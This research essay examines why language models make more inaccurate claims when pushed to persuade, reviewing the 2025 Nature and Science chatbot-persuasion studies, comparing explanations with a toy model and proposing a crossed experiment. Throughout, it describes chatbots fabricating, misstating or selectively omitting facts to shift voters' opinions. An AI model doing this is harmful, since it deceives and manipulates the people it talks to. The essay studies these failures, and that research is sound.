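# Why language models make more misleading claims when pressed to be convincing: training data or conflicting goals

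## The loss of accuracy under persuasive pressure and the explanations offered for it

Large language models tend to make more false claims when someone instructs or trains them to change people's minds. In an experiment before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot set up to win voters over to Kamala Harris told one of them that "Harris supports Medicare for All", a plan for a single public insurance scheme covering all Americans. Harris had backed the plan in earlier years, but by 2024 she had moved away from it and was campaigning to strengthen the existing Affordable Care Act. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had a second AI model check the chatbot's statements against the web, and it gave this one 25 out of 100 for accuracy.

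The study by Lin and colleagues appeared in *Nature* on 4 December 2025, the same day that *Science* published a larger British study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The British study found that the prompts and training methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. In one case the accuracy share, the percentage of a model's checkable claims that the checker rated accurate, fell from 78% to 62%. Lin and colleagues found that in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The British finding concerns how a model changes as the pressure to persuade increases, while Lin and colleagues' finding compares chatbots arguing for different sides under the same pressure. Most of the proposed explanations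 were originally meant to explain only one of these findings.

### How a model comes to write what it writes

*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), the commentary that accompanied the Science study, explains that a language model estimates how probable each possible next word is for any stretch of text. To write a reply, the model repeatedly picks a likely word and adds it to the text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions fit a very large body of text. This stage has no separate score for truth, so a model that gives a high probability to a false sentence is predicting well if people often write that sentence.

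Post-training is any later training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers can train the model to imitate example conversations of the kind they want. They can also use rewards through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained to predict the score.

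Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen candidate replies, and the system sent the person the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers did not use the reward model for reinforcement learning, and the chatbot's parameters did not change.

The prompt is text, usually instructions, placed before the conversation. It changes only the context from which the model predicts, not the model's parameters. The simplest prompt in the British study told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Persuasive pressure means any instruction, selection rule or training reward that favours changing someone's mind.

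### Errors that come from the text

According to the training-data explanation, false claims made under pressure reproduce errors, gaps or slants in the text the model learned from. People who offer this explanation can mean several different things by it.

In the simplest version of the training-data explanation, the model learns false claims from its training text and repeats them when the subject comes up. A learned falsehood is a false claim that a model treats as true because of its training. The Medicare example looks like one, since years of reporting described Harris, correctly at the time, as a supporter of the plan, and a model trained on that reporting would tend to say the same. But the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o together with a model from Perplexity, a company whose models search the web, so it could probably find newer reporting.

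Gordon Pennycook, who co-wrote the Nature study, compared the accuracy gap between right-leaning and left-leaning chatbots with a much-replicated finding that people on the right share more inaccurate material on social media than people on the left do (quoted in Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). As reported, the comparison does not establish a cause. His co-author Thomas Costello went further in comments to MIT Technology Review in December 2025, and linked the gap to the human-written text used to train the models, which includes political communication from the right that tends to be less accurate. This could fully explain the gap only if such text made up enough of the pretraining material to affect what the model writes about a candidate. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the developers of the leading models do not publish their training data.

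A second version of the training data explanation requires only that the text cover the two sides unevenly, even if it contains no false claims. A model may have plenty of accurate material about one side and thin or muddled material about the other, and it guesses when it has to argue for the side it has less on. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, came closest to this view when they wrote that persuasion by AI can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". They stressed that the distortions appeared even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stay truthful. Uneven knowledge would account for that, since an instruction to be truthful does not supply missing facts.

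The remaining version of the training-data explanation is that the model imitates persuasive writing. The training text includes campaign speeches, advertisements, fundraising letters and opinion columns, some of which are looser with facts than an encyclopedia or a textbook. A prompt that asks for persuasion makes this kind of text a more probable continuation. The model then reproduces the genre's habits as well as its tone, and accuracy drops even on matters where the same model would answer a plain question correctly. This version most directly explains why a model becomes less accurate when told to persuade, while repetition and uneven knowledge better explain the gap between the two sides.

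### Persuasion and truth as competing goals

According to the goal-conflict explanation, models make false claims because their instructions or reward favour persuading and give truth less weight, or none.

A little notation makes the idea more exact. Suppose that training, or a selection rule, gives each reply the score

S = P + λA,

where P is the expected change in the listener's belief, A is the accuracy of the reply and λ is the weight on accuracy. An outcome-only reward, which counts the change in belief and ignores how the reply achieved it, sets λ to zero. A reply that is slightly more persuasive and much less accurate then wins every time. With λ above zero the less accurate reply still wins whenever its advantage in P is larger than λ times its loss in A. The reward model in the British study was of the outcome-only kind, since it predicted belief change and nothing else.

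Giving truth zero weight is not enough to lower accuracy, however. Selecting for persuasion lowers accuracy only if persuasive replies are less accurate on average than unpersuasive ones. The December studies do not support the explanation that false claims convince people better than true ones. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that neither article claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive, only that inaccuracy tends to rise with persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the errors were a by-product of packing replies with checkable claims. This made the replies persuasive, but those with the most claims also tended to contain a larger share of false ones. A reward for persuasion can therefore lower accuracy without favouring false claims over true ones.

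When the pressure comes only from a prompt, no reward is computed during the conversation, so the conflict is between instructions, or between an instruction and the habits the model acquired in earlier post-training. In the Nature study, the same prompt told the chatbots to persuade and to use only accurate information. Vargiu and Nai concluded from the British study, where the most persuasive settings also reduced accuracy, that persuasion and accuracy seem to trade off. Their commentary can therefore be used to support both of the main explanations. The Science paper is more guarded, stating only that optimizing for persuasion may make models somewhat less truthful.

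Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, wrote that models may reflect biases or inaccuracies in their training data, and also that the goal of winning an argument competes with the goal of being truthful. She did not choose between these explanations. Her account exaggerates the conflict between goals when it describes the model as fabricating when "prompted to win an argument at all costs". The prompt behind the large drops in accuracy told the model to present lots of high-quality facts, evidence and information. The demand for quantity may have mattered more than any pressure to win at all costs.

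### Running out of true facts, or having few to begin with

David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suggests that a model that has to produce many supporting claims runs out of accurate ones and adds false ones. He told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that the worse facts go in to fill the "fact quota". In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, he described a chatbot at that point as "grasping at straws".

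If a model can find T true facts in favour of a position and makes N claims, with N larger than T, the share of its claims that are accurate cannot exceed T/N. With 15 true facts and 25 claims, at most 60% of the claims can be accurate.

Rand offered this explanation as a suspicion. One result from his own team is weak evidence against its simplest form. In the American experiment, accuracy rose from one message to the next, whereas a chatbot that was steadily using up its facts should have become less accurate. The evidence is weak because those conversations were short and a model could also run out of facts within a single long message.

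Running out of true facts doesn't fully explain why a model makes things up, because it could also stop or write a shorter reply. If it invents a claim instead, something in its instructions or training favours adding a claim over stopping honestly, which is close to a goal conflict. The model may run out of true facts because its training text covered the subject thinly, which leads back to uneven knowledge, or because few facts support the position.

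The last possibility, the weak-case explanation, is that some positions have fewer true facts in their favour, so any advocate for them, human or machine, will err more often. Lin and colleagues print a passage that shows how this could happen. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump suggested that his emphasis on economic growth could lead to policies that help businesses develop cleaner technologies. The checking model gave the passage 20 out of 100, with a note that his administration had rolled back over 100 environmental regulations and withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement. A human canvasser given the same task would have had much the same trouble.

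None of the researchers and journalists named above argues for the weak-case explanation, but researchers still need to rule it out before blaming the training text or the reward for a gap in accuracy between two sides. In the one issue campaign that Lin and colleagues studied, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the chatbots for and against the measure did not differ significantly in accuracy. This could be because both sides had a fair supply of facts, or because the training text on psychedelics is less lopsided than the text on presidential candidates.

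### False claims, misleading claims and lies

Writing about these studies does not always distinguish false statements from lies. According to the subheading of the Science News article, chatbots are equally persuasive whether "telling the truth or lying". In their supplement, Lin and colleagues call the pro-Trump chatbot "much more dishonest" than the pro-Harris one, though they had measured accuracy. MIT Technology Review was more careful in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Chatbots more effective at swaying voters than ads* (2025), writing that the most persuasive models say "the most untrue things".

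A false claim does not match the facts, whatever the speaker believes. Some false claims are also fabricated, with no basis in the evidence available to the model, whether or not the model detects this. It can be hard for an outside observer to tell the two apart. One pro-Trump chatbot supported school vouchers with a story about a Diana Reyes from Las Vegas, whose son had used one to attend a private school. The checking model gave the passage 20 out of 100 because it was one-sided, but its explanation did not establish whether the story was true.

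Rand told Waldron that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) quotes a conversation in which a chatbot discussed trust with a Trump supporter. The chatbot brought up the Bureau of Children's Justice that Harris had created in California and her work for a consumer privacy law, and then the Trump Organization's $1.6 million fine for tax fraud. The supporter ended the chat saying Harris was starting to look really trustworthy. Those facts would not lower the share of claims rated accurate, although the chatbot had plainly chosen them to favour one side.

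The measurements also do not fully separate falsehood from slant, so some low scores reflect opinion or one-sidedness. The checking model gave a passage praising Harris for her transparency 0 out of 100, explaining that the text was subjective and biased, which made its factual accuracy difficult to assess. A referee had raised this worry in the paper's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), asking whether a fact-checker can score a claim such as that Trump handled the COVID pandemic effectively. The checking model did agree well with professional fact-checkers on a separate set of news articles, with a correlation of 0.79, so its scores do carry information about accuracy.

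To lie, a speaker must take a claim to be false and present it as true in order to be believed. Calling a language model's claim a lie therefore requires some evidence of what the model treats as true when nobody is asking it to persuade. Researchers can look for that evidence through belief elicitation, which means asking the model, outside the persuasive task, whether the claim is true. Suppose someone had asked the model behind the pro-Harris chatbot, in a neutral conversation that autumn, whether Harris still supported Medicare for All. A yes would suggest that the model had learned a falsehood. A no would mean that the chatbot had asserted something the model otherwise rejects, which is closer to a lie. The score of 25 out of 100 would be the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Belief elicitation has limits too, because a model's answers can shift with the wording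 of a question and it is not settled that models have beliefs in the sense that people do.

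## What each explanation predicts and the experiment that would separate them

A speaker can make a false claim, such as the one about Medicare for All, because they have a false belief or because they have a true belief but don't care whether the claim matches it. With a simple model of a speaker who chooses among claims, we can state this difference precisely and see why the two causes are hard to distinguish.

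### A speaker who chooses among claims

The speaker has a stock of possible claims in favour of a position and must make k of them. Each claim has a persuasive value v, which stands for how far it would move the listener, and a confidence c between 0 and 1, which is how likely the speaker takes the claim to be true. The speaker gives every claim the score

v + λc

and makes the k claims with the highest scores. As in the score S = P + λA, the weight λ sets how much truth counts against persuasion. But A was the actual accuracy of a reply, which a trainer with a fact-checker could measure. The speaker has only its own confidence to go on, and that can be wrong.

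Each explanation corresponds to a different fault in this speaker. A training-data error means c is wrong, so a false claim looks true to the speaker. A goal conflict means λ is low. The speaker runs out of true claims when k is larger than the number it has.

The formula is only an illustration, since a language model writes word by word and does not choose from a list, but research on human speech has used similar formulas. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes a speaker who wants both to inform and to persuade, with a parameter β for the strength of the wish to persuade. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a related formula to language models in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They gave the models short scenes, such as one where someone has to comment on another person's bad cake, and used the answers to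 infer how much weight each model put on being informative and on being kind. The weights moved as expected when a prompt told the model to favour one aim over the other. A prompt alone can therefore change something like λ, although commenting tactfully on a cake is very different from arguing about politics.

### A worked example with five claims

Suppose the stock holds five claims. A, B and E are true. C is false, and the speaker rates it as probably false. D is also false, but the speaker is confident that it is true, so it is a learned falsehood. The last row gives D's scores after better training text has lowered the speaker's confidence in it.

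| Claim | Truth | v | c | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 3 | 0.9 | 12 | 3.9 |
| B | true | 2 | 0.9 | 11 | 2.9 |
| E | true | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| C | false | 5 | 0.2 | 7 | 5.2 |
| D | false | 4 | 0.9 | 13 | 4.9 |
| D, corrected | false | 4 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.1 |

If the speaker makes two claims, then with λ = 10 it picks D and A, and only D is false. With λ = 1 it picks C and D, which are both false. After the training text is corrected, the speaker with λ = 10 picks A and B, which are both true, while the speaker with λ = 1 still picks C and D. The correction therefore removes one false claim with λ = 10 and none with λ = 1.

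This makes it impossible to say in general how much of the error is due to each cause. For example, the speaker with both faults makes two false claims. Correcting the text first brings no improvement, and raising λ afterwards removes both false claims, so the goal seems to account for all of the error. Raising λ first removes one false claim, and correcting the text then removes the other, which suggests an even split. At an intermediate weight, λ = 3, the speaker picks D and A before the correction and A and C after it, so the correction replaces a falsehood the speaker believed with one it doubted.

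A speaker that runs out of facts can make false claims without either fault. With D corrected and λ = 10, a speaker that has to make four claims uses A, B and E, then picks C, which is false. A quarter of its claims are false even though it puts a high weight on truth and its confidence is roughly right throughout. If it could have stopped at three, all of its claims would have been true.

Epidemiologists have long studied how to divide blame among causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains that the strength of one cause depends on how common its partner causes are. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) gives the example of an imaginary group of 1,000 people with 35 cases of disease. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to 55, more than the 35 cases that occurred,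 because the 21 cases that needed both exposures are counted twice. In the five-claim example, the shares add up to less than the total. When both faults are present, correcting the text alone removes neither of the two false claims and raising λ alone removes one, because either fault is enough to let D in.

The results also depend on the mix of conversations studied. According to *Diversity and its causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that how much of a trait's variation is attributed to genes and how much to environment depends on the genotypes and environments in the sampled population. Chatbot studies face a similar difficulty. If nine conversations in ten have λ = 10 and the rest have λ = 1, correcting D removes 0.9 false claims per conversation on average. If the proportions are reversed, it removes 0.1. The percentage of a chatbot's errors attributed to training data would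 therefore mean little without a description of the prompts used.

### Predictions for one change at a time

The explanations still differ in what they predict when researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

| Change | Training-data explanation | Goal-conflict explanation | Running out of true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: persuade instead of explain | Little change, unless the prompt evokes looser kinds of writing | More false claims | Little change |
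| Side argued: switch to the other | More false claims for the side the text covers wrongly or thinly | About the same on both sides | More false claims for the side with fewer true facts |
| Number of claims: ask for more | No steady rise in the false share | No steady rise in the false share | False share rises once the true facts are gone |
| Supply of facts: put more true ones in the prompt | Fewer false claims where the new facts correct an error or fill a gap | Little change if the false claims persuade better | Fewer false claims |
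| Truth instruction: add one | Little change | Fewer false claims | Fewer only if the model may also make fewer claims |
| Training text: correct it | Fewer false claims | Little change | Little change, unless the correction adds true facts |
| Belief elicitation: ask whether a false claim is true | Yes, or unsure where the text was thin | No | No, or unsure |

If the false share rises with the number of claims, that is evidence that the speaker is running out of facts. In the five-claim example with λ = 1, going from two claims to four lowers the false share from 100% to 50%, because the speaker uses the most persuasive claims first and those happen to be false. With λ = 10 and D corrected, the same change raises the false share from zero to 25%. A rising share is not proof, because more claims usually mean a longer reply, and length could cause errors in some other way.

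The results of instructing the model to be truthful are harder to interpret. If the instruction reduces misleading claims, the model probably had better claims available but didn't favour them without the instruction. If it doesn't, the model may have learned the falsehoods, or it may have kept favouring persuasion because the instruction didn't change λ.

The weak-case explanation makes most of the same predictions as the explanation that the model runs out of facts, but they differ on what would help. A model that runs out because its training text was thin will do better with richer training text or with relevant facts supplied in the prompt. These remedies will help less when the position has few true facts in its favour, because there is little to supply.

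The version of the training-data explanation in which models imitate campaign speeches and advertisements is the hardest to separate from the goal-conflict explanation. Both predict the same results when researchers change the model's goal or elicit its beliefs. Only changing the persuasive writing in the training text would distinguish them.

Researchers have made many of these changes separately. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the prompt and the rule for selecting replies, and Lin and colleagues varied the side argued. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, varied the length of replies without a persuasive goal. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, planted medical misinformation in training text. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models on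 an outcome-only reward and then on one with a penalty for misconduct. Adding that penalty is close to setting λ by hand. They also asked the models about their own fabrications. None of these experiments combines a change in the pretraining text with a change in the goal, and the five-claim example suggests that either change alone can give a misleading answer.

### Misleading a listener with true statements

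The predictions in the table concern false claims, but a persuader can influence a decision considerably without making any. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both put the chance of guilt at 30% before the investigation. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, and must by law report the full result honestly.

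Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, since innocence is more likely. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead her to convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor does best with one that gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then get that result. The judge who sees it calculates

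P(guilty | incriminating result) = 30 / (30 + 30) = 0.5,

which leaves her indifferent between the verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. She convicts 60 defendants in 100. Half of them are innocent, and the prosecutor has reported nothing false.

This judge may not be misled, because she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and draws the correct conclusion from it. A judge who mistook it for a fully reliable inquiry would be certain of guilt in all 60 cases and wrong in 30. A voter talking to a chatbot is probably more like the second judge, because the voter does not see which facts the chatbot left out. The chatbot also has more freedom than the prosecutor, who cannot conceal a result once he has it. Listeners who suspect a motive have some defence. As *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* points out, a speaker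 who is eager to persuade but offers only weak evidence probably has nothing stronger.

The speaker with λ = 10 and a corrected D shows the same gap between accuracy and candour. Its two claims, A and B, are both true, but it prefers them to E only because they persuade better. Raising λ further would not change that, because it is equally confident in all three. An experiment on misleading claims therefore has to measure what listeners come to believe about the subject, as well as the accuracy share.

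### Crossing the training text with the goal

The deciding experiment would vary both the training text and the goal. Researchers would pretrain some models on ordinary text and others on a corrected version of it, with false statements about the chosen subjects replaced by true ones. The corrected version should keep the same amount of text on each subject and the same proportion of speeches, advertisements and news. Every model would then argue for the same positions under two goals. The neutral goal would be to explain the case for a position to a reader who wants to understand it, and the persuasive goal would be to win the reader over. The number of claims would be the same in every condition.

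The positions should also be matched so that each has about the same number of true supporting facts, and more of them than the number of claims required. Otherwise, a weak case or running out of true facts could explain the errors. To control for the model's own leaning, the matched positions should include equal numbers that the model would and would not support if asked neutrally. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether language models argue more persuasively for true answers than for false ones, but the true answer was always the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. The test therefore could not separate the effect of truth from the effect of the model's leaning.

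The experiment would produce four error rates, one for each combination of text and goal. If correcting the text lowers errors and the goal makes no difference, the training-data explanation is sufficient. If the persuasive goal raises errors and correcting the text makes no difference, the goal-conflict explanation is sufficient. If both effects appear and are additive, each explanation would account for part of the error.

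The five-claim example gives a different pattern if λ = 10 stands for the neutral goal and λ = 1 for the persuasive one. With the original text, the speaker makes one false claim under the neutral goal and two under the persuasive goal. With the corrected text, it makes none under the neutral goal but still makes two under the persuasive goal. If a real experiment gave this pattern, it would mean that the training text contains harmful errors, but that correcting them would not reduce the false claims a chatbot makes under strong pressure to persuade.

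The correction might instead help only under the persuasive goal. One possible reason is that the model imitates careless persuasive writing, and the correction made that writing more accurate. Another is that the model has learned to believe a falsehood so useful in argument that it comes up only there. Belief elicitation could help distinguish the two. High error rates in all four conditions would be the least informative outcome, since the correction might have failed to change the model's beliefs.

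Correcting the text may change λ as well as c, so even a clear drop in errors would not show which change caused it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented documents about AI systems behaving well to the pretraining text, at about 1% of the total. The resulting model chose the harmful one of two actions in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained without those documents. Much of the difference remained after identical post-training. The scenarios were multiple-choice questions about conduct such as avoiding shutdown, so they provide little direct evidence about political claims, but they do show that training text can shape what a model tends to do as well as what it treats as fact. Training on many careful, accurate campaign speeches might therefore make a model more careful in general.

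### What the experiment would cost

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used to train AI. One run per text would not be enough, because Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) found in *Rewriting History* that repeating exactly the same stretch of pretraining gave different results, which they attributed to noise from spreading the work over many chips. Three runs for each of the two texts would take roughly 120,000 chip-hours at that size, before any post-training. If the persuasive pressure came from a reward instead of a prompt, each model would also need separate training for each goal.

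Finding the text to correct may be harder than paying for the chips. Nadkarni and colleagues edited portions of a pretraining corpus to stop models learning particular facts, such as the capital of France. When they replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, the models still answered 31 to 67 percentage points better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was between 17% and 44% of the documents in the portion. Replacing that many would upset the balance of subjects and styles that the experiment has to preserve. They also consider anything more refined than a search for terms computationally intractable across a full corpus of billions of documents. A false political claim can be worded in hundreds of ways, so a search for terms would miss many of them.

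Other designs would need less compute. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments inside a single pretraining run, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and found little interference between them. The same method could be used to correct the text on a random half of the subjects and leave the rest alone, so that one model supplies both sides of the comparison. This would also help with a shifting λ, since a model that had become more careful in general should be more careful on both halves. However, Bordt and Pawelczyk's 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 25% of questions about facts they had deliberately inserted, so a model that small might not absorb the corrections.

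*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) describes grafting, a way to use larger models without repeating the post-training. Researchers often install a belief by training a finished model on invented documents that treat it as true. Nutter and colleagues found that this makes the model worse at distinguishing real entities from made-up ones. In one test, it raised the probability the model gave that the fictional Tyrell Corporation was real from 3% to 53%. Such a model would probably fabricate more under any goal, and researchers could mistake this side effect for a training-data error. Grafting instead trains the pretrained model on the documents, then adds the resulting change in parameters to the finished model. This reduced the Tyrell figure to 18%. With five false facts, grafting installed the beliefs slightly less firmly than the usual method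 (82 against 93 on a scale of 100), but it avoided 73% of the damage to the model's judgments about made-up entities.

An experiment could use one round of fine-tuning to instill false beliefs in a model, then compare the original and fine-tuned models with and without the goal of persuading. This would show how learned false beliefs affect a model's claims when it tries to persuade, but not how many such beliefs models learn from ordinary training text.

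## Political conversations on 707 issues in the United Kingdom

The British study in *Science* randomly assigned people to chatbots under stronger or weaker pressure to persuade, and checked the chatbots' claims. It did not alter any pretraining text, so it covers only half of the experiment described above, but it is the largest body of evidence available for that half.

### Three experiments on one plan

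Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with British adults from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Each person rated a policy on three scales from 0 to 100. One policy was that the country should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. The person then exchanged messages with a chatbot for two to ten turns and rated the policy again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group mostly chatted about topics like dogs or digital books. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the two groups' final ratings.

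Hackenburg and colleagues' three experiments involved 42,357 different people, according to the methods section of their published paper. Their July 2025 preprint counted 76,977 participants, and *How do AI models persuade?*, the announcement by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, put the figure at over 76,000. The published paper keeps the larger total, which is the sum over the three experiments and so counts anyone who joined two of them twice.

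The first experiment compared 13 models, from a very small one in Alibaba's Qwen family to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The second tested ways of making models more persuasive, mainly on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The third used four commercial models: GPT-4.5, two versions of GPT-4o, and xAI's Grok-3-beta. People in the first round of the first experiment discussed one of 10 issues, and the later rounds drew on 697 others.

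Every chatbot in the persuasion groups was instructed to win the person's support for a stance without revealing that aim. Each was also randomly assigned one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. None of the eight included an instruction to be truthful. No condition had a model explain an issue neutrally, so the study compares degrees and kinds of persuasive pressure but can't show how accurate the same models would have been on the same issues without any.

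### Counting the claims and checking them

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract checkable claims from 668,823 chatbot messages. They told it to leave out common knowledge and to phrase each claim so that it made sense on its own. This produced 466,769 claims, about seven for every ten messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, with a short reason and links to its sources. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

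Two professional fact-checkers did the same work by hand on 198 messages. The average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at r = 0.87 (1 is a perfect correlation), and the average of their accuracy scores correlated with the AI checker's at r = 0.84. The fact-checkers' accuracy scores correlated less with each other (0.67) than with the AI checker's (0.69 and 0.84), so most of the remaining disagreement may come from the difficulty of the task.

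The validation has some weak points. The researchers chose messages whose accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100, which produces a higher correlation than ordinary conversations would, since most claims in those score well. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which made far fewer claims than the models whose accuracy fell most. The checker's scores could also correlate well with people's overall but be too low for obscure statistics, which are harder to confirm on the web than familiar ones. The checker may therefore have marked down some true claims, which would exaggerate the errors of a chatbot instructed to offer unfamiliar facts.

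Accuracy figures from different experiments are also not comparable. GPT-4.5's accuracy share was 70% in the second experiment and 81% in the third, although both used the same list of issues and ran within weeks of each other. The comparisons below are therefore within one experiment wherever possible.

### Asking for facts

The most persuasive of the eight strategies was to prompt the chatbot to act as a canvasser who specialises in information. The prompt included instructions to use data points, research findings and specific studies, and to provide "NEW" information that the person was unlikely to know. Across the experiments, this prompt shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt with only the instruction to be as persuasive as it could.

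In the third experiment it had these effects on the four models:

| Model | Claims per conversation: other prompts | Claims: information prompt | Accuracy share: other prompts | Accuracy share: information prompt | Persuasive effect: other prompts | Persuasive effect: information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 10.9 | 90% | 84% | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 82% | 72% | 10.5 | 15.5 |
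| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 27.8 | 78% | 62% | 11.8 | 15.4 |
| Grok-3-beta | 13.0 | 35.3 | 73% | 45% | 9.0 | 11.8 |

All four models made more claims, persuaded better and were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Across the eight prompts, information density correlated with persuasion at 0.77, though with so few prompts the estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim corresponded to about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

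Conversations with more claims were not always more persuasive. In the third experiment, a prompt that told the chatbot to stress how many other people agreed produced about 12 claims per conversation but persuaded slightly less than the basic prompt, which produced about four. Grok made the most claims of any model in the table but persuaded less than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o. Across all conditions in the study, the researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

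The table also provides a rough test of whether models make false claims because they run out of true ones. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were accurate suggests that the March 2025 GPT-4o made about seven true claims and two false ones per conversation under the other prompts, and about 17 true and 10 or 11 false under the information prompt. (These figures are approximate because the researchers averaged accuracy over conversations, not over claims.) So under the other prompts, the model made about two false claims per conversation while leaving about ten true ones unused, which it would not have done if it made false claims only after running out of true ones. However, averages over hundreds of issues can hide a few where the model did run out of facts, and a statistic that suits one conversation may not fit into another.

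The results better fit a looser version of the idea, that the model's material gets steadily worse as it goes on. Rand suggested something close to this. Only a little over half of the roughly 18 claims that the information prompt added were accurate, compared with 78% of those the model made without it. Less than a third of Grok's added claims were accurate.

The information prompt is a poor test of whether persuasion and truth conflict as goals, because persuading was the goal under all eight prompts. The prompt changed both the number and kind of claims the model made. A chatbot that cites a study can get the finding, the figure or the study's existence wrong, while one that tells a story about a neighbour's heating bill may make very few claims that anyone could check. The 16-point drop for GPT-4o combines these effects, and the study has no condition that separates them.

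### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Letting the reward model choose among candidate replies (12 in the second experiment, 20 in the third) is a cleaner test. In the comparison condition, the person received the chatbot's reply without any selection. To limit overfitting, the reward model was also trained to predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation, but it was never trained to predict whether a reply was accurate. Both conditions used the same mix of prompts, the same list of issues and the same chatbot parameters, so the two chatbots had learned the same things from the same text. Any difference in accuracy therefore has to come from the selection rule.

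For the two Llama models combined, selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from about 7.3, and lowered the accuracy share by 2.22 points. The 95% interval for the loss in accuracy runs from 1.3 to 3.1 points, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that rewarding persuasion alone makes a model's output less accurate, as the goal-conflict explanation predicts, but the effect is small. The training text still matters, because selection can only pick a false reply if the model has already written one.

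However, selection also increased the number of claims, by 1.15 per conversation. In the table above, each extra claim goes with a loss of 0.6 to 1.3 points of accuracy, depending on the model. At that rate, the extra claims would account for 0.7 to 1.5 points of the 2.22-point loss, or between a third and two thirds. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate comes from other models under a different manipulation. It suggests that much of the loss came from a preference for fuller replies, and that little of it has to be explained by a preference for false ones.

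Selection by the reward model had less effect on the commercial models. In the third experiment it made them 0.80 points more persuasive, while their accuracy share fell by 0.30 points, a change not distinguishable from zero. This result is an exception to the abstract's statement that the methods that increased persuasiveness also "systematically decreased factual accuracy". In the second experiment, selection did not make the commercial models more persuasive. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

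Picking the best of 12 or 20 replies is mild pressure, because the model was reasonably likely to write the winning reply anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can push much further in the same direction, so 2.22 points is not necessarily the upper limit on the effect of rewarding persuasion.

### Copying persuasive conversations

In the second experiment, the researchers also tried to make the Llama models more persuasive by training them on persuasive conversations from the first experiment. They predicted each person's final opinion from their starting opinion, politics and other characteristics, kept the quarter of conversations that had moved people furthest beyond the prediction, and trained the models to imitate 9,270 of these.

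The share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points in models that copied those conversations. It should have fallen if the conversations had succeeded because of their false claims. The models also made slightly more claims than before (0.42 more per conversation), so they did not become more accurate by saying less. Their persuasive effect rose by 0.26 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

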